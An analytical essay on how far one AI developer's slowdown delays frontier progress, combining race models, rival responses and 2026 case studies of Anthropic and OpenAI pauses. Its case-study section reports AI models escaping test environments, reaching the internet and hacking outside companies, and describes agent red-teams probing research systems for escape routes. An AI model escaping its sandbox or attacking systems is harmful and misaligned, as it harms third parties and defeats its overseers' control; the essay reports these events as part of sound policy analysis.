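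"Memoryless" models make the strong assumption that a firm's past research has no effect on its present chances of success. Doraszelski (2003) criticizes them for this in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. In his model, a firm's chance of success depends on both its current effort and the knowledge it has built up, which may fade over time. He gives the example of a laboratory that starts no new bacterial cultures but can still make the discovery from those already growing.

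An AI developer that starts no new training runs still has its results and half-finished experiments, so its chance of a breakthrough would not drop to zero on the day it stopped. The constant-chance model therefore overstates the immediate effect of stopping. But a developer with years of accumulated knowledge probably has a better chance of a breakthrough than a newcomer, so stopping it would delay the frontier more than the equal-chance formula implies.

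When developers have unequal chances, stopping one that accounts for a share p of the combined chance per month lengthens the expected wait by p/(1 − p). With five developers whose shares are 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent, stopping the strongest makes the wait 67 percent longer, and stopping one of the weakest makes it 5 percent longer. The average increase, weighted by each developer's chance of being first, is 45 percent. The effective number of developers in this field is 3.4, and putting it into 1/(N − 1) gives 42 percent, which is much closer to that average than the 25 percent for five equal developers.

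### Progress as a shared sum

A third possibility is that all developers push the same frontier forward. If they publish their findings, copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, a discovery by one soon benefits them all. The frontier's monthly progress is then the sum of their contributions, and slowing one developer delays the frontier in proportion to its share of that progress, whatever its rank. If a developer that supplies 20 percent of the progress stops for five months, the frontier loses one month's worth of progress.

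With equal shares, stopping one of N developers for d months delays the frontier by d/N months. If the stop is permanent, the frontier moves at (N − 1)/N of its former pace, and the time to reach any given level grows by a fraction 1/(N − 1), as in the breakthrough race. A permanent stop is also where the result differs most from that for the maximum, because the delay grows without limit. With eight equal developers, a permanent stop by one sets the frontier back another month and a half every year for as long as the others continue.

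The formula assumes that progress is proportional to effort, which probably overstates the loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a version with diminishing returns. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed, with half of all computing power going into capability research. In one variant, every company publishes its findings immediately, so they all work from a single frontier, whose speed depends on their average research effort.

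If one of three companies stops its research in that variant, average effort falls by a third, and Gan's formula gives an arrival after 20.3 months. If the pace were proportional to effort, it would be 27 months. The delay is smaller partly because, in the model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace, so losing some of it slows research less than proportionally. Computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower effort has more of it when it reaches each later stage. With two, four and eight companies, stopping one lengthens the period by 23, 9 and 4 percent, compared with 100, 33 and 14 percent if the pace were proportional to effort.

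In Gan's main model, companies keep their findings secret, so each has its own frontier. Three identical companies would all finish after 18 months, and if one stops while the others keep up their research, the others still finish at 18 months. If companies instead publish their findings immediately, the same stop delays the frontier by 2.3 months. Gan treats immediate publication as an ideal case, noting that real releases lag and that companies keep some research private.

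Each developer's progress presumably depends on both its own work and a common pool of advances. Suppose each source accounts for half, and four developers contribute equally to the pool. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six months, the pool grows a quarter more slowly, so its rivals lose an eighth of their speed. At the end of the six months, the frontier is 2.75 months behind its old schedule, with two months due to the lost lead and 0.75 to the smaller pool. If the last of the four stops instead, the frontier still loses 0.75 months, whereas it would lose nothing if the developers progressed independently.

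These models give similar results for a short delay by a randomly chosen developer. The next table gives the average delay of the frontier, in months, when one of N developers stops for a month and a half. The breakthrough race again assumes that each developer would need 24 months on its own, and the shared sum uses proportionality.

| Model | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, exponential with mean 3 months | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
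| Maximum, uniform over 6 months | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Breakthrough race | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Shared sum | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

When a delay d is short compared with the usual lead, nearly all of it carries through to the frontier if the slowed developer would have been first. The expected frontier delay is then close to d/N, as it is under the shared sum. The main exception is a crowded uniform field, where the lead is often shorter than the delay. The two models give different results for long stops and when we know who is slowing down. If a leader with a two-week lead stops permanently, the frontier slips two weeks under the maximum, but under the shared sum it loses a fixed part of all future progress.

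### Where the measured field departs from the assumptions

The formulas that use N assume that developers have equal chances and that their positions, or their dates of success, are independent. The maximum also assumes that all developers move at the same steady pace, apart from the slowdown itself. The actual field violates all three assumptions.

Nine developers were within a year of the frontier in June 2026, but their chances of being the next leader were far from equal. OpenAI had set six of the previous seven records. Slowing a likely leader delays the frontier more than the formulas imply, and slowing a developer further behind delays it less. For a company such as Anthropic, which has been in or near first place, 1/9 would greatly understate the chance of leading next.

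In June, OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.2 months based on benchmark scores and by 1.8 months by the calendar. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a permanent stop by OpenAI would have delayed the frontier by less than two months, and that a stop by any of the other eight developers would not have delayed it at all. Google was five months behind, but that gap would have mattered only if OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped. However, measured capability jumps with each release, so a lead of 0.2 months can grow to three months when the next model comes out. The figures are therefore better for showing how small the effect of one company's stop can be than for predicting the effect of any particular stop.

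Developers don't progress independently, which is harder to correct for because it has two opposite effects. They buy similar chips, read the same papers and sometimes train on the answers of each other's models. This keeps them closer together than independent developers would be, so leads are short. If the frontier is the maximum across developers, stopping a leader with a short lead delays the frontier only a little. But followers that depend on the leader will slow down once it stops, so the frontier will be delayed by more than the lead. The measured lags reflect the first effect but not the second.

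## How rivals respond when one developer slows

If rivals keep their pace, the leader's slowdown delays the frontier by no more than its lead. When that lead is only a week or two, a small change in the rivals' speed can affect the delay more than the lead does.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops for d months, and its nearest rival meanwhile works at v times its former speed. If the rival overtakes the leader before the stop ends, the frontier is by then

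L + (1 − v)d

months behind its old path. L is the whole delay if the rival does not react (v = 1), and (1 − v)d is what its reaction adds or takes away. With a lead of half a month and a stop of six months, the delay is half a month if the rival keeps its pace and 1.1 months if it slows by 10 percent. If it speeds up by 10 percent, the frontier ends up slightly ahead of its old path, and the stop has made AI progress faster.

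A rival may slow down because it feels less pressure, because it loses ideas and methods it used to take from the leader, or because it follows the leader's example. It may speed up because it sees a chance to take first place. Chips, money and staff may also move to it from the slowed developer.

### Competitive pressure

Economists have long disagreed about whether having more rivals makes firms work harder, and two classic models of the same race lead to opposite conclusions. In Loury's model, each firm decides at the start how much to invest and cannot get the money back. More rivals make the investment less likely to pay off, so each firm invests less.

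Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how firms pay. Their firms spend money every month until someone wins, then stop. Under that assumption, each firm spends faster when it has more rivals. It raises its monthly spending x until

h′(x) · (V − W) = 1

Here h′(x) is the extra chance of success per month from spending one more dollar a month, V is the value of the prize, and W is the value of still being in the race with a chance of winning later. A firm that wins now gets V but gives up W. The more rivals it has, the more likely it is that someone else will win soon, so W is smaller, and the firm gains more by winning now and has more reason to hurry.

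In Loury's model, the remaining developers therefore spend more if one leaves the race for good, which makes up for part of the loss, but in Lee and Wilde's model they spend less, which adds to the loss. The table shows how much longer the expected wait for a breakthrough becomes when one of several identical firms drops out. It assumes that quadrupling a firm's spending doubles its chance of success, and that firms do not discount future money.

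| Number of firms | No reaction | Loury | Lee and Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2 | 50% | 41% | 80% |
| From 4 to 3 | 33% | 22% | 43% |
| From 8 to 7 | 14% | 8% | 16% |

When the number of firms falls from four to three, each remaining firm works about 9 percent faster in Loury's model and 7 percent slower in Lee and Wilde's. When it falls from eight to seven, firms in Lee and Wilde's model slow down by only 1 percent, because a firm with six rivals is under nearly as much pressure as a firm with seven.

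AI developers have both kinds of cost. A company that has built a data center cannot undo the expense when a rival withdraws, but it can cut back on hiring or rented computing. Neither model is much use for predicting the effects of a six-week delay, which is too short for most companies to change their budgets. Both also treat all firms as equals. In a well-known model of industries with two firms, tougher competition makes evenly matched firms spend more on research but discourages a firm that has fallen behind. If a leader pauses long enough for a distant second to catch up, both might therefore work harder afterward.

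A company can change its release dates much faster than its budget. This was discussed in the comments on Karnofsky (2023), *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, an essay about ways to make a catastrophe less likely. Karnofsky called helping AI companies the riskiest item on his list, but thought it could well do good. A critic objected that a careful company at the frontier pressures the leader into developing and releasing its systems faster and with less care.

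Karnofsky replied that this effect "seems small by default in a setting with lots of players," since the leader would feel pressure anyway. The critic answered that there were not lots of players, since hardly anyone else had deployed systems as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) three to five months closer, mainly because they believed OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic.

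Karnofsky doubted that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much. The critic thought that three to five months was, if anything, too low, because an early release attracts money and talent, which speed up everything that follows. Karnofsky answered that some release would have attracted them eventually, so attracting them three months earlier should bring transformative AI forward by no more than three months. He added that a later ChatGPT would have delayed policymakers' attention to AI.

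Neither Karnofsky nor the critic had data on how OpenAI chose its release dates, and the critic called their own estimate vague. Karnofsky also had a personal stake, since he was married to Anthropic's president, and he later joined the company. But his distinction between products and capability is sound, because a release date can move by months while work on the next model continues. The critic's estimate also assumes that investment depends on when the public sees a product.

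In 2023, when no other company had matched GPT-4, the critic had a stronger argument than Karnofsky about the number of rivals. By June 2026, nine developers were within a year of the frontier, which fits Karnofsky's premise better. He had already said in the exchange that the harm from adding one more competitor seemed to have fallen since mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out.

However, pressure to release may come mainly from the one or two closest rivals. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that few of the many AI companies are at the frontier, so Anthropic still pushes OpenAI to release products with somewhat less care. Even a company indifferent to catastrophic risk has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security flaws, but it is less willing to wait if a competitor might release first. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang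 to Compute Crunch* likewise describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies that define the course of AI, but warns against dismissing Google.

If those two are each other's only serious competition, a long stop by one would remove most of the pressure on the other, even with seven more developers within a year of the frontier. In that case, Lee and Wilde's figures for a small field are a better guide than those for a large one. Google's return to the top of a major index by the autumn of 2026 makes it less likely that the two have no other serious competitor, because a company that had dismissed Google as a rival in June would have been wrong within months.

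### Lost spillovers

Some followers keep up with the leader only through spillovers, the methods and ideas they pick up from its work, and they get no new ones once the leader stops.

Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit a month, and a follower advances by 0.8 units a month on its own, plus 0.05 for every unit it is behind. When the follower is 4 units behind, it gains an extra 0.2 units a month from the leader, for a total of 1, so the gap stays the same.

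Now the leader stops for six months. As the follower catches up, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it slows down. It needs about 4.5 months to close the gap, instead of the 4 it would need at its old speed. From then on it is at the frontier and advances only by its own 0.8 units a month. By the end of the sixth month, the frontier has advanced by 1.2 units instead of 6, which puts it 4.8 months behind where it would have been. If the follower could advance by 1 unit a month unaided, the frontier would be only 4.0 months behind.

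The difference grows after the leader resumes work. The leader starts 1.2 units behind the follower but advances 1 unit a month, compared with the follower's 0.8, so it regains first place about six months later. Until then, the frontier moves at the follower's slower speed and loses another 1.2 months. This brings the total delay to six months, the same as if there had been no rival. With a self-sufficient follower, the delay stays at 4.0 months and the former leader remains in second place.

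A dependent follower therefore holds the lead only temporarily, as long as the old leader comes back at full speed. The argument against slowing alone is weakest in this case, because the slowdown delays the frontier by its full length and the developer regains its lead. If the old leader never returns, the frontier falls another 0.2 months behind its old path every month.

Slowing the leader can also slow rivals that learn from it, but one self-sufficient rival is enough to undo this effect. If a developer 4 units behind can advance by 1 unit a month unaided, the frontier is 4 months late however much the others depend on the leader. Suppose each close rival has an independent 50 percent chance of being self-sufficient. The chance that at least one is self-sufficient is then 50 percent with one rival, 75 percent with two and 94 percent with four. Having more rivals therefore weakens this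 effect too, though less so if they all learn from the same leader.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published an experiment alongside its R1 model that compared two ways of training a mid-sized Alibaba model. After long training by trial and error, the Alibaba model solved 47 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on answers written by R1, a method called distillation, it solved 73 percent. R1 itself solved 80 percent. Copying a stronger model thus worked far better than training independently, but the weaker model did not surpass the one it copied.

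In that experiment a company copied its own model. Distillation between companies is harder to prove, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that complain of it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing the same with Claude. Even if these accusations are true, they do not show how fast the accused companies would advance without the answers, which is the rate used in the example.

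Ideas also spread without anyone copying a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* notes that a research paper and the hiring of the researcher Noam Brown had already hinted at OpenAI's direction. By mid-2024, every major developer was publishing research on giving models more computing power while they answer. Rivals already working on the same idea before the leader releases anything lose less when the leader stops, and they can keep learning from one another.

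Growth in computing power also helps followers advance. In a comment reproduced in Karnofsky's *Playbook*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, estimated that effective computing power, which reflects better methods as well as more chips, grows fourfold or more a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of another's resources could build an equally dangerous system within one to two years. Some of the better methods may come from the leader, so this growth might slow if the leader stopped, but it would hardly end.

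The effect on rivals also depends on how the developer slows down. If it delays its next training run but keeps selling its current model, rivals can still imitate that model. If it trains a better model but holds it back, rivals cannot query the new model or train on its answers, which may slow followers that rely on imitation and so lengthen the leader's lead.

### How carefully rivals work

Pressure can also affect how much time developers spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams that differ in capability, each of which decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it has chosen, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does.

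In the simplest version of the model, the teams know one another's capabilities, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The runner-up therefore takes no precautions, since a disaster would be no worse for it than losing. The leader takes only the precautions it has time for without losing its lead. If full precautions take three months and the leader is one month ahead, it can take a third of them, which leaves a two-thirds chance of disaster.

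In this version, adding teams increases the danger if it shortens the leader's lead. If teams are spread uniformly over six months, the average chance of disaster is 42 percent with two teams, 61 percent with four and 78 percent with eight. When one of four teams leaves the race, the average chance falls from 61 to 53 percent, because the leader among the remaining teams is usually further ahead of the next one. But if positions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three months, extra teams do not shorten the average lead, and the chance of disaster is 37 percent however many teams there are.

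A leader can use its lead to pause for safety work. In this version, if it pauses for longer than its lead, a team that takes no safety precautions overtakes it. This is the strongest form of the argument against slowing alone, but much of its force comes from assuming that the teams are totally hostile to each other. If each team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, a leader with a one-month lead takes two thirds of the precautions and the runner-up takes one third.

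Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds.

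The player who had advanced further won a prize of 100 units, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses held up. People in the 90 percent group were not significantly more careful than those in the 60 percent group, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. When the players were level and the participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the participant's odds of playing Unsafe next by 80 to 90 percent.

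The finding in the title is less secure. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimates also show the opposite pattern after a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, with that player somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again when ahead.

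Taken at face value, the experiment gives some support to slowing down, because a developer that chooses safety makes its rival more likely to do so too, and a rival that gets ahead may feel less need to take risks. But the slowed developer falls behind and might be tempted to cut corners once it resumes. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one player's choice on the other's. The players risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI company can harm people who have no part in the race.

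Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show how the number of rivals changes behavior. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but with language models as the players. The models tended toward extreme strategies and varied less than people do, so they may not be a good stand-in for company executives.

### The example set to rivals and governments

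Some people favor one developer slowing down alone because of the effect on observers. When a company warns of catastrophe while building ever more capable AI, people ask why it does not stop. If it gives up revenue and risks its position, its warning becomes harder to dismiss, and politicians may consider rules they would otherwise have ruled out. Supporters point to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, whose public warnings in 2023 led many researchers and officials to take the risks more seriously, though the warnings did little to slow research directly.

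*Against racing to AGI (2025)* makes a related case about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and so creates part of the danger it is supposed to guard against. Advocates of racing, by contrast, treat it as the best choice whatever the other side does. If the paper is right, restraint by one developer should make its rivals somewhat less eager to race.

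Karnofsky expects at least some rivals to welcome a slowdown by one developer. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, after joining Anthropic, he imagined how competitors who may not care about the risks would react if Anthropic slowed down: "This is awesome! Now we have a better chance of winning." They would also find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier. He thinks too many developers want to race, so they are not waiting for someone else to stop first.

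Both of these positions may be right, but about different companies, in which case the outcome depends on the number of rivals. If even one close rival continues at full speed, it sets the pace of the frontier, whatever the others do. Suppose each rival has a 70 percent chance of slowing down too, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do, and so that the frontier slows, is 70 percent with one rival, 34 percent with three and 6 percent with eight.

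The true chances could be better or worse than this. Once several companies have slowed down, the next may be embarrassed to refuse, or it may see more to gain from being the only one that hasn't slowed. How rivals behaved during the pauses of 2026 is better evidence than any assumed percentage.

The number of developers matters less when a slowdown is meant as an example to governments, because a law can bind eight companies as well as two. A slowdown that made such a law more likely could delay the whole field even if no rival slowed voluntarily. But a government can bind only companies within its reach, and in June 2026 four of the five developers six to twelve months behind the frontier were Chinese. A slowdown in the United States would have to influence the Chinese government too, or an American law would delay progress at the frontier only until those companies caught up.

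A developer's slowdown sets an example only if others can see it and believe that it is costly. Holding back a release meets both conditions, since the lost sales make the cost believable, but it hardly slows progress at the frontier. A delay in pretraining would set an example only if the developer let outsiders verify when its training runs start and stop.

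## What happened when developers slowed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down more than once in 2026, which gives real cases to compare with the calculations. Anthropic kept a finished model from the public in the spring and put off training another in the autumn. OpenAI twice interrupted its reinforcement learning (RL), the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. It also shelved a new model. Most of the dates come from the companies, chiefly from Amodei and two OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

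| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | Who says so | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos models | General release | February to June | Amodei | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and Meta released Muse Spark, both in April |
| OpenAI's summer pause | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI | Anthropic said its safeguards prevented such problems |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | That run only | Until August 28, start unknown | OpenAI | As above |
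| OpenAI's September pause | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to October 1 | OpenAI | By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyberattacks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | From September 28 | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google and Alibaba released new models in November |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | November to January at the earliest | Amodei | OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released new models in November |

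### The withheld Mythos models

Amodei described the Mythos decision in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic. It was one of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but let only a small group of cyber defense partners use them until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei's estimate that the delay used up much of a several-month lead also comes from his reply to Calvin. He was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to make the loss look large.

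The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough estimate of how long Anthropic's hold delayed public access. According to *AI 172 The First Fable*, the Mythos-class model that the public got in June was Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had matched its score on the index on April 23. If the February models were already as capable as Fable 5, an immediate release would have come 1.8 to 2.7 months before GPT-5.5 Pro, depending on the day in February. Anthropic's hold lasted about four months, but it delayed the public's access to a model of that level by less than three, because OpenAI released one first.

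This applies the rule about the smaller of the delay and the lead to products. It doesn't show that the frontier itself advanced later, because the Mythos models already existed. It also doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic was in what it could build, since OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 Pro in some form before April 23.

Anthropic held the models back because of their skill at cyberattacks, an area where its lead over some rivals was longer. Constantin noted that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such models. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can run it without Anthropic's safeguards. OpenAI could cut short the commercial benefit of being first within about two months, but an openly available attack tool of similar strength took much longer to appear.

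Deployment of Fable 5 stopped again within days of its release. On the seventh day of this pause, the newsletter writer thezvi put the chance that it would end by July 1 at slightly below 50% in *AI #173*. He thought no filter could reliably block the disputed cyber requests without broadly removing the model's ability to write code. On Epoch's June scores, the pause did not lower the best publicly available capability, because a rival model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 0.3 points higher than Fable 5.

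### OpenAI's interruptions

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI said its whole response, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

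However, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, as well as some work on its coming model, Astra, that met the new security requirements. It did not mention halting pretraining in either post. Pausing RL on certain models for two weeks probably delayed the company by less than two weeks, though the slower restart of other work may have brought the total delay to two weeks.

The hold on the largest RL run is harder to measure. On August 18, OpenAI described the run as "planned" and still on hold, but on September 1 it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had paused, so outsiders cannot tell whether the run had begun before the hold. If the hold started no earlier than July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the attack, it lasted between ten days and five and a half weeks. As of September 1, some smaller experimental runs were still waiting.

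OpenAI also delayed Astra's release because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber concerns. Astra came out in early September. The only effect of the summer's interruptions visible to outsiders was a delay of at most several weeks in one release, whose original date OpenAI had not announced.

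The new monitoring may slow research for longer than the pause itself. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it covers. If a company had a fixed amount of computing power and used all of it for monitored work, about 83 percent would be left for the work itself. If quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, as in Gan's model, the company would progress about 9 percent more slowly. About every five months, it would lose as much progress as in a two-week pause. The true loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing in this way, but the announced length of a pause can still be a poor measure of the slowdown.

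Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive and reassigned the engineers to secure its systems with the help of AI models. That probably slowed products more than research.

The September pause was shorter but broader. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped both RL and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on October 1, by its own count 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Researchers who rely on AI to write code and run experiments lose that help when internal use stops, so a day of this pause may have slowed OpenAI's research more than a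 day of the summer pause.

During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws they could use to move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* noted that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against unauthorized behavior. The halt resembles the Mythos decision more than the two pauses, since the model already existed. It also makes it harder to measure the delay caused by the earlier hold on the largest RL run. OpenAI had described the larger runs it held back as work on future versions of Astra. If GPT-6.1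 was one of those versions, its release date would have shown how long the hold delayed it, but OpenAI halted the rollout for a different reason.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams working on RL, pretraining and running models. In November it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

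Anthropic might make up a six-week delay in a training run by working faster afterward, but the transfer of more than 100 people will leave their old teams smaller for as long as they stay away. If that slowed Anthropic's capabilities work by 5 percent for a year, the company would lose about another two and a half weeks. The 5 percent is an illustration, because nobody has published how much the transfers slow this work.

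Amodei disclosed two further delays, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring. The second delay could affect the frontier more, because it also limits the model's use in Anthropic's own research.

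### The pace of the frontier

The best measured capability rose faster in the second half of 2026 than before, even though most of the year's slowdowns fell in that period. The best score was 6.2 points above that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in mid-June and 17 points above it in Epoch's later profile of that model. Even if the later scores date from the beginning of December, the best score rose nearly 11 points in five and a half months, or about 2 points a month, compared with the 1.25 that Epoch had measured since 2024.

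Epoch's revisions make the calculation rough. In the late-May version, the gap was only 2.7 points. Starting from that version would make the gain larger and the pace even higher, at about 2.3 points a month. Either way, there is no sign of the frontier slowing.

The slowdowns may still have had an effect too small to see in the index. OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day pause add up to 25 days. If each day had delayed the frontier by a full day, it would have lost 1 point at the older rate or 1.6 points at the newer one. Both losses are smaller than the 1.9 points that revisions alone added to GPT-5.5 Pro's score between late May and mid-June, though the model had not changed.

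Progress also sped up for other reasons. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, attributed much of the company's faster improvement to help from AI, WSOC-TV reported. In September, Amodei said the wider acceleration began around the summer, when OpenAI first paused. Frontier AI might have improved even faster without OpenAI's interruptions.

The timing of slowdowns also creates a bias, because companies do not slow down at random. OpenAI gave "rapid progress in our internal research" as one of the reasons for tightening its safeguards, along with the Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's cyber abilities. If unusually fast progress makes a company pause, its next release may be a big step forward despite the pause, and someone comparing scores before and after could conclude that pausing speeds up AI.

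Holding back a finished model changes rankings at once, while some other kinds of slowdown take much longer to affect them. In the results that Anthropic published in November, OpenAI's entry was still GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 had just taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google. OpenAI might have ranked higher if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it in September, though nobody outside the company can say how that model would have scored.

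Anthropic's delay cannot explain those rankings. The models released in November had been pretrained months earlier, so delaying a training run due to start that month could not have changed Anthropic's position then. If a model is released six months after pretraining starts, one begun in early January would come out in early July 2027 instead of late May. The first ranking that could show the effect is more than half a year away, and other delays and breakthroughs will have affected it too.

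### What rivals did

The effect of OpenAI's pause is hard to isolate because its rivals' circumstances changed at about the same time. KTVU listed similar disclosures by four companies in 2026: OpenAI on July 21; Anthropic on July 30, after a review of 141,000 test runs showed that Claude had hacked three organizations; Meta on August 5; and Google on September 18, about attacks by Gemini on three companies in May. Each rival therefore had its own reason to tighten security. If a rival slowed down in August, it may have been reacting to its own incident, and comparing OpenAI with the others would understate the effect of OpenAI's pause.

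The first public reactions give little support to the hope that rivals will follow when one developer slows. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the company's earlier restriction of GPT-2 as a "misplaced worry," according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*. He preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them. Three months later he was delaying Astra because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic's example may have contributed to that change, but the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra are enough to explain it.

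Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August announcement by saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might call for such a pause. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that both companies were slowing some releases and giving certain partners access first, but neither was stopping. The financial news site PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's announcement with faster work at Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On November 30, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

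An earlier example assumed a 70 percent chance that any given rival would also slow down. These reactions make that figure look optimistic for the first weeks after an announcement. But public statements are only part of the evidence, because a company that denies any need to pause may still delay a risky training run without announcing it, and would have little reason to credit a competitor.

There is no sign that rivals sped up because of a pause. The November releases came within ten days of one another, but companies plan such launches long in advance, so the timing doesn't show what each would have done if OpenAI had carried on in September. Two weeks is probably too short for a rival to hire more researchers or buy more chips in response, so these cases provide little evidence about the reactions that would matter most in a long slowdown.

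OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity also makes it harder to know what the company would have trained without a pause. In September it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At the same time, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with his staff. Pausing training frees computing power for paying customers, so a company gives up less by pausing when capacity is short. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for that reason.

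### Whether outsiders can check

Anyone studying these cases has to trust the companies about what they planned, what they stopped and when they resumed. The most important fact about Anthropic's pretraining delay is the original date, which critics doubted from the start because no outsider had seen it. Training schedules often slip for ordinary reasons, and if Anthropic would not have been ready before January anyway, the announced delay did not slow it. Amodei wrote that the company chose the delay "primarily in order to give us time" for security and alignment work, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The word "primarily" leaves room for other reasons, but he did not list any.

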